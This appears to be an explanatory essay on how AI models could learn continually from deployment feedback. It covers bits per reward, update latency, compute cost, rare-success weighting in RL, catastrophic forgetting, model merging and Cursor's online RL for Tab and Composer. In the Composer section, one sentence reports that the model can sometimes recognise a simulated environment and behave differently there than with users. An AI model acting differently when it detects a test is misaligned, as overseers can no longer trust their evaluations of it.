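Text carries far more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a token carries up to 16 bits of new information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can guess much of the text. In Jin and colleagues' data, messages that refined a request or commented on a reply averaged 272 characters, or about 68 tokens. At 3 bits per token, a message of that length carries about 200 bits, as much as 200 verdicts when passing and failing are equally likely. A document of 5,000 tokens would carry 15,000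 bits.

The difference is larger still per unit of computation. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast website, bits per unit of computation equal samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 1% of the time, the model gets about 0.000008 bits for each token it writes. Learning to predict text gives almost 400,000 times as much per token. The Oxford essay estimates that tasks at the frontier in 2025 took roughly a million tokens per attempt, so the model would get at most a millionth of a bit per token, even at a 50% success rate.

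These are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. A typing error contains several bits because it is surprising, but they aren't worth learning. Whether the code worked is only one bit, but it is almost always relevant. Reinforcement learning has also produced very large gains in mathematics and programming. The Oxford essay suggests that it works well for learning a narrow skill in depth, while training on text gives a model its breadth.

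Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* offers indirect evidence for the limit. LoRA trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the model's original weights alone. The lab trained an eight-billion-weight model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At most one bit of reward per attempt gives a total of no more than 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training only 3 million extra numbers with LoRA worked as well as training all the weights, as the lab had predicted. When the model learned from large collections of text instead, small versions of LoRA did worse than full training. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from less than 700 kilobytes of rewards over 5.3 million attempts. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because a small update might also be enough if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable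 at things it can already do.

The simplest direct test is to have a model memorise a secret number. A number between 1 and 1,024 contains 10 bits. A model that is shown the answer gets all 10 at once, but one that receives only "right" or "wrong" would need about 512 guesses on average, even if it never repeated one. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, bledden compared such methods in 60 small training runs and reports that the results agreed with the theory.

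Corrections also helped more than verdicts in Tablan and colleagues' bank simulation, where agents learned through written notes. When the agent was told only that it had failed, it could note what to avoid but not what to do. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved.

### From feedback to release

A learning cycle has four stages: waiting for feedback, computing the update, checking the new model and delivering it. Running more copies brings in more feedback but doesn't shorten the wait for it. A chat user may answer within a minute, but an agent that writes a million tokens at 100 tokens a second takes almost three hours to finish, and only then can the company learn whether the work succeeded. A million such agents running at once would produce a million results, but the wait would be the same. Han and colleagues looked at whether users were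 still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, which takes two weeks to measure however many people use the product.

Updating a model can take minutes or days. In the experiment by Li and colleagues at Tencent, one update took about 4 minutes with batches of 512 responses and 34 minutes with batches of 8,192, including the time to generate the responses. Han and colleagues trained each new version with about 10,000 updates, which took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

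The time needed for checking depends on what the company wants to rule out. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 1.6 million replies from each version to detect a 10% change in a reaction that users give to 0.1% of replies. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day could collect them in two minutes. Rare harms take longer to detect. If the new version does something dangerous once in 10 million replies, the company needs 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it tested the new version on 1% of traffic, that would take 29 hours, during which real users would be exposed to the fault.

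Delivery takes anywhere from seconds to hours, depending on the network. Suppose that computing the update takes half an hour, checking takes two hours and delivery takes ten minutes. The wait for feedback then makes the following difference:

| Feedback | Wait | Whole cycle | Cycles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's next message | 5 minutes | 2 h 45 min | 61 |
| Result of a long agent task | 3 hours | 5 h 40 min | 30 |
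| Whether the user stays for two weeks | 14 days | 14 days 2 h 40 min | 0.5 |

The company could release new versions more often by starting each cycle before the previous one ends. But it would then be training its newest model on feedback about an older one.

### Why old feedback loses value

Delay does little harm when the model learns from text that people wrote. It matters more with scores, because a score is for something the old version did and the new version might not do.

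Suppose the old version chose approach A half the time and approach B the other half, while the new version chooses A 90% of the time. To estimate how well the new version does from old attempts, the trainer has to multiply each result by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. An estimate from a thousand old attempts is then about as precise as one from 610 new attempts. If the old version had chosen A only 1% of the time and the new one chose it half the time, a thousand old attempts would be worth about 40 new ones, because the ten that used A would carry half the weight in the estimate.

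Long responses make this much worse because the ratios for successive tokens multiply. If the new version is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Trainers therefore often correct each token separately, as Thinking Machines Lab did, or cap the ratio. Both methods keep training stable but make the correction less accurate.

The correction also requires the probabilities the old version gave to its tokens. A company can save these for its own model. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't get them for the OpenAI models in their data, so they left the correction out and accepted some bias. Their model still improved, which suggests written feedback is useful even when another model wrote the reply.

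A better remedy is often to have the current model do the task again. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts users gave old replies, then used it to score new replies as soon as the chatbot wrote them. Training no longer had to wait for users, and the replies were always recent. The reward model's average scores also predicted the rate of hearts across ten other versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. The method works less well for distant outcomes such as whether users keep coming back, which Han and colleagues found much harder to predict.

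For long tasks, a judge can score each step before the task ends. Wang and colleagues use a separate model to score each action based on what happened right after it. They run serving, judging and training as independent processes, so users never wait for an update and judging doesn't have to be fast. In their simulations, an agent adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. But the judge's scores are only estimates, and a step that looks good may turn out to be a mistake hours later.

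### The computing bill

Training on every token served would take about three times as much computation as serving it, because a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token and computing the gradient takes about four more.

If a trillion-weight model wrote 720 billion tokens a day, training it on all of them would take 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day. That is about a fifth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. About 125,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do this. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for both serving and training.

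Whether a company could learn from every token it serves depends on how it divides its hardware between training and serving. In one of Epoch AI's projections, 80% of a company's computation goes to training and 20% to serving. Learning from every served token would then take three quarters of the training computation. If the company split its hardware equally, it would take three times the training computation. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that serving already uses more computation than training, which would push the requirement above three times.

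The difference in hardware time is smaller than a factor of three. A processor writing a reply has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. During training, it processes all the tokens of a finished text together. Writing many replies at once also speeds up text generation. Li and colleagues' machines generated text up to 2.29 times as fast with batches four times as large.

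Some methods need more compute than a single training pass. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method adds a forward pass to measure how the user's message changes the model's predictions, so it uses as much compute as four forward passes instead of three. Jin and colleagues' second method writes 64 answers for every request and has the reward model score each one. But a company that trained on only the most useful 1% of its tokens would need just 3% of its serving compute for a standard training pass, plus the compute to find those tokens.

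### The latency wall

Even with unlimited processors, an update takes a minimum amount of time, because a model's layers work in sequence. Epoch AI estimates this minimum from the speed of Nvidia's hardware:

1. One large matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among eight processors in a server takes another 9.2, for a total of 13.7.
2. Each layer needs four of these in sequence on the way forward and four on the way back, so it takes at least 8 × 13.7, or 110 microseconds.
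3. If the model is spread across many servers, messages take longer, and the minimum rises to between about 270 and 440 microseconds per layer.

For a model with 120 layers, this comes to 13 milliseconds on a single server and about 50 milliseconds at 400 microseconds per layer. At the slower speed, a trainer could make 1.8 million updates a day. A day's text from a million copies, divided into batches of 16.8 million tokens, needs about 43,000 updates, which would take a minimum of just over half an hour. Learning from text is therefore far from reaching the latency wall. Today's updates take much longer than the minimum because the processors also have to do the arithmetic.

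Learning from the model's own attempts has a much longer minimum time, because the model has to write its tokens one after another. Each token needs a forward pass through all the layers, which takes at least 6.6 milliseconds for the 120-layer model on one server. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore takes at least 66 seconds, about 5,000 times the minimum for an update, and one of a million tokens takes almost two hours. Some techniques shorten these times by producing several tokens per pass. A million copies can try a million approaches during those two hours, but an attempt that builds on their results can't begin until they finish.

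## Which missing skills could be learned in parallel and kept?

A model that lacks a skill may still succeed at it once in a million tries, or it may have no chance because the skill builds on something else it hasn't learned. Running more copies helps a great deal in the first case and much less in the second. The company also has to add each new skill to weights that already store the model's other skills.

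### A million attempts at once

Suppose an attempt at some task succeeds once in a million tries. A person who makes 20 attempts a day will need 50,000 days, or about 137 years, on average. If a million copies make one attempt each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With three attempts each, the chance rises to 95%. If an attempt takes an hour, the copies will probably do in three hours what would take one person more than a lifetime.

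The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Identical copies can make different attempts at the same task because language models choose each token partly at random. But the copies share tendencies, so adding more of them won't help find an approach to which the model assigns zero probability.

On long tasks, feedback on each step can help more than running a million copies, because the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If the model must make ten choices and gets each right one time in ten, only one attempt in 10 billion succeeds. A million copies making one attempt an hour would need 10,000 hours on average, or about 14 months, to succeed once. If a program could score each choice separately, around ten attempts per choice would be enough.

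### Giving a rare success more weight

The model doesn't benefit from a success until training makes it more likely to repeat it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the update is proportional to

(r₁S₁ + r₂S₂ + … + r_N S_N) / N

where Sᵢ is the gradient that would make attempt i more likely. With one success in a million attempts, the update is that attempt's gradient divided by a million. The copies have found a solution, and averaging has almost erased it.

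One remedy is to filter out the failures and divide by the number of successes, K, instead of by N. Another is the reward normalisation in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, this multiplies a successful attempt's gradient by √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. For one success in a million, that is about 1,000:

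| Method | Weight of the one success in the update |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.000001 |
| GRPO | 0.001 |
| Average over successes only | 1 |

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called MaxRL on the last of these averages. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise p, the probability of success. MaxRL comes close to raising ln p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so a task that the model completes one time in a thousand counts a thousand times as much. How close it comes depends on the number of attempts. On average, MaxRL gives a task this weight:

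(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

For a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, the weight is 16 with 16 attempts and about 632,000 with a million attempts. The second weight is the 63% chance of at least one success, multiplied by a million.

Tajwar and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through a million computer-generated mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a method without this scaling with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. They also trained Qwen3 models with up to four billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems. With a perfect checker selecting correct answers, the MaxRL models needed between a half and a twentieth as many samples as the GRPO models to solve the same share of test problems.

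For tasks that produce a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) weights an attempt with score R by e^(βR), divided by the average of e^(βR) over all attempts. If β is 3 and four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2, the best attempt gets a weight of 3.48 and each of the others gets 0.17. Raising β concentrates the update even more on the best attempt, but a high value early in training made learning unstable.

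None of these methods can learn from a group of pass-or-fail attempts that all fail. They also compare attempts at the same task, typically in groups of 8 to 128, while a million users bring many different tasks. If the model succeeds at a task once in a million attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.0016% chance of including a success. To have a good chance of finding one, the company would have to notice that the task is both valuable and hard, then have a very large number of copies attempt it.

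### Recognising a success

Giving rare successes more weight also increases the damage a false success can do. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds, and a checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 10,000. In a million attempts, it will accept about 100 failures along with the one real success, so about 99% of the accepted attempts are wrong. A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the expected number of false successes from 100 to 0.01.

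Software that checks mathematical proofs can meet this standard but a user's thumbs-up cannot, so parallel search suits proofs and programs far better than medical advice or customer service.

A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful over many updates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified version of GRPO, accuracy rises as long as good answers score higher than bad ones on average. But normalisation can magnify very weak evidence. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. If only one list in a group of eight contains a rewarded item, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One run with such rewards broke down after about 850 steps, although another model trained normally after the researchers added a control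 on length.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences between scores into large ones, even when the differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with noisy graded rewards and made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. A company pooling ordinary user ratings would probably do better with mild scaling and many examples.

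### Skills that build on one another

A search in which every attempt comes from the same version of the model cannot make use of what the attempts reveal. To see how much this matters, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-120b 25,600 attempts at each of several research problems. In one arrangement, the original model made all the attempts independently. In the other, it made 512 at a time and its weights changed after each set, for a total of 50 updates. Lower numbers are better for every problem in this table:

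| Problem | Independent attempts | With 50 updates | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of a program on Nvidia H100 chips (microseconds) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| The same program on older A100 chips | 9,220 | 2,198 | 4,531 |
| Upper bound in a combinatorics problem of Paul Erdős | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
| Upper bound in an autocorrelation inequality | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50973 |

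The updates account for only part of the improvement, because later attempts could also start from earlier solutions. A search program that reused solutions but left the weights unchanged reached 1.50719 on the autocorrelation problem, closing about 40% of the gap between the result from independent attempts and the result with updates. That program was at a disadvantage because its long prompts left many attempts without room to finish. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts beat the human record too.

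Some skills must be learned in a strict order. Suppose a skill has 100 stages, and the model cannot succeed at a stage until the previous one is in its weights. The model then needs at least 100 learning cycles, whether the company runs a thousand copies or a billion. If each cycle takes 2 hours 45 minutes, as in the earlier example where feedback comes from the user's next message, that takes eleven and a half days. If each stage needs two weeks of feedback, it takes almost four years.

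The limit is softer if a copy can guess its way through several stages. Say that it has a one-in-ten chance at each new stage and that the company can see how far every copy got. Among a million copies, about one will get through six new stages in a row. If the whole model masters those six stages after one update, the 100 stages need 17 cycles:

| Copies, one attempt each | New stages per cycle | Cycles for 100 stages |
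|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 million | 6 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 12 |

Multiplying the number of copies by ten adds only one stage per cycle. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They studied tasks with H stages in which d known features describe the situations and actions. An algorithm releases a version of its strategy, collects N attempts with it and then releases the next version. In the worst case, the number of releases must be at least proportional to

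H / log_d(NH)

rounded up in the denominator. More attempts per release help only through the logarithm. Huang and colleagues give medical treatment as an example. If the early stages of a treatment don't work, patients may refuse to continue, so doctors learn very little about the later stages.

The proof also shows that if every copy must follow one fixed strategy, the number of releases grows with d × H, where d is the number of features and H is the number of stages. Letting the copies try different strategies reduces this to roughly H alone. With 50 features and 100 stages, that means about 5,000 releases in the first case and about 100 in the second. The theorem describes worst cases in a simplified mathematical setting, and real skills may be easier.

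Choices without stages are even easier to learn. For picking the best of several fixed options, *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) cites proofs that the number of rounds need only grow as log log T, where T is the number of attempts. Squaring T, from a million to a trillion, adds about one round. A company could learn in very few updates which of two greetings users prefer.

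An online exchange about brain-like AI included a thought experiment about how much human learning is sequential. Ten copies of a model similar to an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. The question is whether someone could then combine all ten hours of learning in one model that is no worse than a model that did all ten activities in a row.

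The essay argues that copies could learn sufficiently different subjects in parallel, especially if they merged and split again often. Some subjects have to be learned in order, as people have to learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before more advanced algebra. This position falls between two replies that the essay imagines. A machine-learning engineer says the field has long combined parallel learning this way, while a biologist says brains never evolved to do it and there is no reason to expect it to work.

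A commenter replied that the imagined biologist was begging the question. Animals cannot split and merge, so they would not have evolved parallel learning even if it were possible, and its absence in them is no evidence either way. The commenter also argued that more data gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, just as someone facing a maze full of deadly traps would want to watch as many other people as possible run through it. The author agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but wanted to know whether it would shorten 30 years of learning to 15, 5, or 2.

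The answer depends on the share of learning that has to happen in order. If that share is s, then n copies that divide the rest perfectly need

30 × (s + (1 − s)/n) years

With unlimited copies, 30 years of learning would take 15 years if half of it had to be done in sequence, 5 if a sixth did, and 2 if a fifteenth did. Nobody has measured this fraction for a general education. Trucks, baking and sandcastles are easy to divide among copies because none of them is a prerequisite for the others.

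### Catastrophic forgetting

Combining ten hours of learning also requires adding new knowledge without losing the old. New training can cause a sudden loss of old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it remains a problem in large language models.

A model trained only on a new fact can lose an old one, even when its weights could fit both. Suppose a model computes w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, a and b. Its weights are both 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. It now has to learn that the answer is 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Training on that example alone can change only w₁, because b is 0. This raises w₁ to 3, and the old answer becomes 4. Training on both examples leads to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which gets both right.

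This is why developers mix old material into new training, a method called rehearsal. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of rehearsal on language models taught several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set, compared with 84.8% when each update included a sample of the earlier material.

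They also found that a model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, while one that learned them in sequence recalled 31.0% with rehearsal and about 12% without it. This favours pooling, because a batch that mixes lessons from many copies is much closer to training on everything at once than to a single copy learning one subject after another. But a deployed model would also keep learning over time, so each month's lessons would still come after the previous month's.

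When an eight-billion-weight model learned six sets of facts with rehearsal, it retained nearly all it had learned from the earlier sets, but its recall right after training on each new set fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the last. Some of the decline may be specific to the method, which allows only weight changes too small to alter the model's stored 4-bit values. In one full cycle of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell by 13.7 points.

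It is unclear whether larger models forget less. Transformer mentions some evidence that they forget more, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites studies in which larger models with more pretraining forgot less, though they still forgot some of their abilities.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

The source of the training data has a large effect on forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. Here the source was a much larger Llama model, and they kept only its correct answers. They taught each model one skill and tested it on the others, as well as on mathematics and safety. The numbers below are percentage points:

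| Model and skill taught | Supervised: gain in the skill | Supervised: change elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain in the skill | Reinforcement: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | −27.8 | 18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | −38.5 | 14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | −36.4 | 60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | −5.6 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
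| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | −14.6 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | −29.2 | 29.2 | +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data, which is written by the current model. A simpler form of reinforcement learning, without GRPO's normalisation, taught the model less but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers that the original model had written before training began did not give this benefit.

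Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proposed a reason. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly in style A 45% of the time, correctly in style B 5% of the time, and incorrectly the other 50%. Training the model only on its own correct answers moves it toward 90% A and 10% B. Supervised training on the answers of a teacher that always uses style B moves it toward 100% B. Both results are perfectly accurate, but the second is much further from the original model.

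Researchers measure this distance as KL divergence. One version averages ln(q/p) over the new model's answers, where p is the old probability of an answer and q is the new one. For the filtered answers it is ln 2, or 0.69, because each correct answer has become twice as likely. For the teacher's answers it is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that filtering produces the closest possible set of probabilities in which every answer is right.

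They found that a closely related version of the measure, which averages over the old model's answers, predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in how much a small network forgot about recognising clothes as it learned to sort digits into odd and even, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models. Supervised training on teacher answers chosen to keep the distance as short as possible made the small network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their own experiments, so the distance may not fully explain forgetting.

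Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The unchanged weights had again stayed the same because of rounding to 2-byte numbers. With 4-byte numbers, training changed weights throughout the model and performance was the same.

These results point to an advantage of identical copies that Hinton and Steinhardt don't mention in their arguments. Since every copy of a release has the same weights, an attempt by one is on-policy for all the others. Chen and colleagues warn that learning from other agents' experience is riskier for a model than learning from its own, but this doesn't apply when the other agent has the same weights.

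The advantage applies only to skills the model already performs some of the time. No copy will guess the box numbers on a new tax form, however many try. The model has to learn them from text that someone else wrote, and that kind of training causes more forgetting. Parallel search is therefore best for making a rare ability reliable, while pooling what users know requires more protection for the old weights.

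### Changing only a few weights

One form of protection is to store new facts where they disturb little else. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When a new batch arrives, they score each slot by

share of the batch's memory lookups × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

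where B is a number of batches of ordinary text and b is how many of those batches use the slot. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots. If a slot accounts for 1% of lookups but every one of 1,000 ordinary batches also uses it, its score is 0.01 × log(1), or zero. A slot with 0.1% of lookups that only nine ordinary batches use scores about 0.005. Training changes the second slot and leaves the first alone, because the first probably does something general, such as handling grammar.

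Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after training on all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates, which changed 500 slots at a time. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods. If copies that learned unrelated facts changed different slots, averaging their updates would also cause less interference, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

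Later results are more modest. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a half-billion-weight Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests of older abilities changed by about a point or less. LoRA and full training produced larger gains but more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory layers to existing models. With full training, the model learned little and its mathematical reasoning was severely damaged, while with sparse updates it learned quickly and forgot very little. These models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model may behave differently.

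### Do separate fine-tunes combine?

A fine-tune is a further round of training on a particular kind of data. Gwern, whose design for a central trainer was described earlier, argued with a critic about whether fine-tunes from different copies can be combined. The critic was responding to a claim that AI systems derived from one model would collaborate better than people because any fine-tune could be applied to all of them. They replied that, as far as they could tell, fine-tunes did not combine this way.

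Gwern answered that a fine-tune is a gradient step on a batch of data, and that training on more than one processor already combines such steps. People talk about "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, when they mean hundreds of instances that share updates. Gwern said that delays in sharing updates reduce efficiency somewhat, and that only the size of the loss is open to dispute.

The critic then explained that the objection was about very different tasks, such as predicting DNA sequences and predicting computer code. A model with 70 billion weights trained only on a large DNA database should predict DNA better than one of the same size that also had to learn all the code on GitHub. If DNA made up 1% of the training data, a model with limited capacity might learn many small facts about English phrases before it learned an important pattern found in half of all mammalian genomes.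 Running 1.2 million identical copies would lose the benefits of specialisation, and specialised copies would no longer have the same weights.

Gwern doubted that specialist models would outperform general ones, and saw the preference for specialists as part of a broader prejudice against large general models. Even if specialists did prevail, all copies of a DNA model could still share updates with one another, as could all copies of a code model.

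Gwern is right about pooling as Steinhardt described it, where copies start from the same weights and combine their changes often. The DiLoCo experiments support this, since their workers took hundreds of steps on different topics between averages with little loss. The critic's argument is stronger for fine-tunes that are trained separately for a long time or that teach incompatible behaviour. If one company wants its assistant to answer in a single sentence and another wants a full page, averaging their updates serves neither. The forgetting experiments also show that a fine-tune can work well on its own task while ruining performance on several others.

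### Merging, adapters and shared modules

A company that wants specialists can still try to merge them afterwards. A common method subtracts the original weights from each specialist's weights and adds the differences, or some fraction of them, back to the original. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.54 in a legal specialist and 0.50 in a cooking specialist. A plain average of the specialists gives 0.52, which halves the legal change, while adding the full differences keeps all of it. If the cooking specialist's weight had moved to 0.46, the two changes would cancel and the merged model would lose some of each specialist's skill.

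Merging, like weight averaging, requires models that share a starting point. Developers mostly transfer skills between unrelated models by training one on text the other generated.

Separate adapters avoid the cancellation. A LoRA adapter for a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights can consist of two thin grids with a total of 640,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 100 million weights it modifies. The company can keep one adapter for law and another for cooking, and load whichever a conversation needs. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but not for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

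An active adapter can interfere with the original model's knowledge, as the 71% drop in Lin and colleagues' experiment shows. The system must also choose which adapter to load, and a legal question about a restaurant kitchen may need two. Copies can still pool their updates to each adapter, but an adapter that serves a thousandth of the users learns from only that fraction of the experience.

Researchers at the University of Southern California went further and let agents exchange whole modules. In their system, SKILL, all agents have the same fixed network, and each adds a small module for the task it has learned. *AI That Teaches Other AI* (Hardesty, 2023) describes a test in which 102 agents each learned one image-recognition task, such as telling flower species apart or finding diseases in chest X-rays, and then shared what they had learned. Every agent could then do all 102 tasks. Including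 communication time, this was 101.5 times as fast as one agent learning the tasks in sequence.

The speed-up was 99.5% of the largest that dividing the work could give. The tasks were ideal for this approach because a model can learn to recognise cars without first learning to recognise flowers, and separate modules cannot overwrite one another. The result is weak evidence about skills with prerequisites, or about a conversation that draws on twenty skills at once.

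Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) propose larger collectives of this kind in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*. Each agent would keep its own model, learn a series of different tasks and request knowledge from other agents when it needs it, whereas in most federated learning many devices improve one central model. They would measure how much more n agents learn than one in a given time, and how much sooner they reach a given level. The speed-up could exceed n, since an agent that uses knowledge from a related task doesn't start from zero. With millions of agents, though, each would need a way to find out which others had learned something relevant, which Soltoggio and colleagues list as an open problem.

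## Which deployed systems already learn from their users, and what have they gained?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has come close to the pooling that Steinhardt described. It has trained two of its models on users' reactions to the models' output and released new weights several times a day. Programming suits this approach because users constantly show what they think of a model's code by keeping or deleting it.

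### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, for a total of over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is better to show nothing when the code so far doesn't show what the programmer wants. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. It hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to make a suggestion.

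Cursor's simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A thousand suggestions with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn an average total of 200 × 0.75 − 800 × 0.25 = −50, while a thousand with a 30% chance would earn +50. A company that wanted a stricter model could use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether Tab jumps to other places in the code.

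Training doesn't require anyone to know p, the chance that a user accepts a certain kind of suggestion. The model acts partly at random, so it shows that kind with some probability q, and its average reward is q × (p − 0.25). Each acceptance raises q, and each rejection lowers it by a third as much. Over many users, these changes add up to increase the average reward, raising q when p is above 25% and lowering it when p is below.

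This calculation is exact only for suggestions made by the version being trained. Cursor therefore releases each new version and records how users respond to it before making the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70, a 30% drop in unwanted interruptions. This improvement came from better selection of when to make suggestions, and there is little evidence that Tab could predict edits it couldn't predict before.

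### Composer

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. The model can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and it behaves differently there than it does with users, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

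Cursor therefore added training on real use, in cycles of about five hours:

1. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. The trainer computes a change to all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of programming tasks.
5. If the new version is not significantly worse on any of them, Cursor releases it.

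The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say training needs large batches to make progress. They expect older data would make learning even harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

By Steinhardt's measure, a billion tokens is 3.8 human-equivalent years. If Cursor collected 5 billion tokens per cycle, Composer would gather about 90 years of experience a day, less than 4% of the 2,500 a day that Steinhardt forecast. Many of those tokens would be code that the model only reads, so its own output would amount to fewer years.

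Cursor measured the benefit on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and others the new one:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

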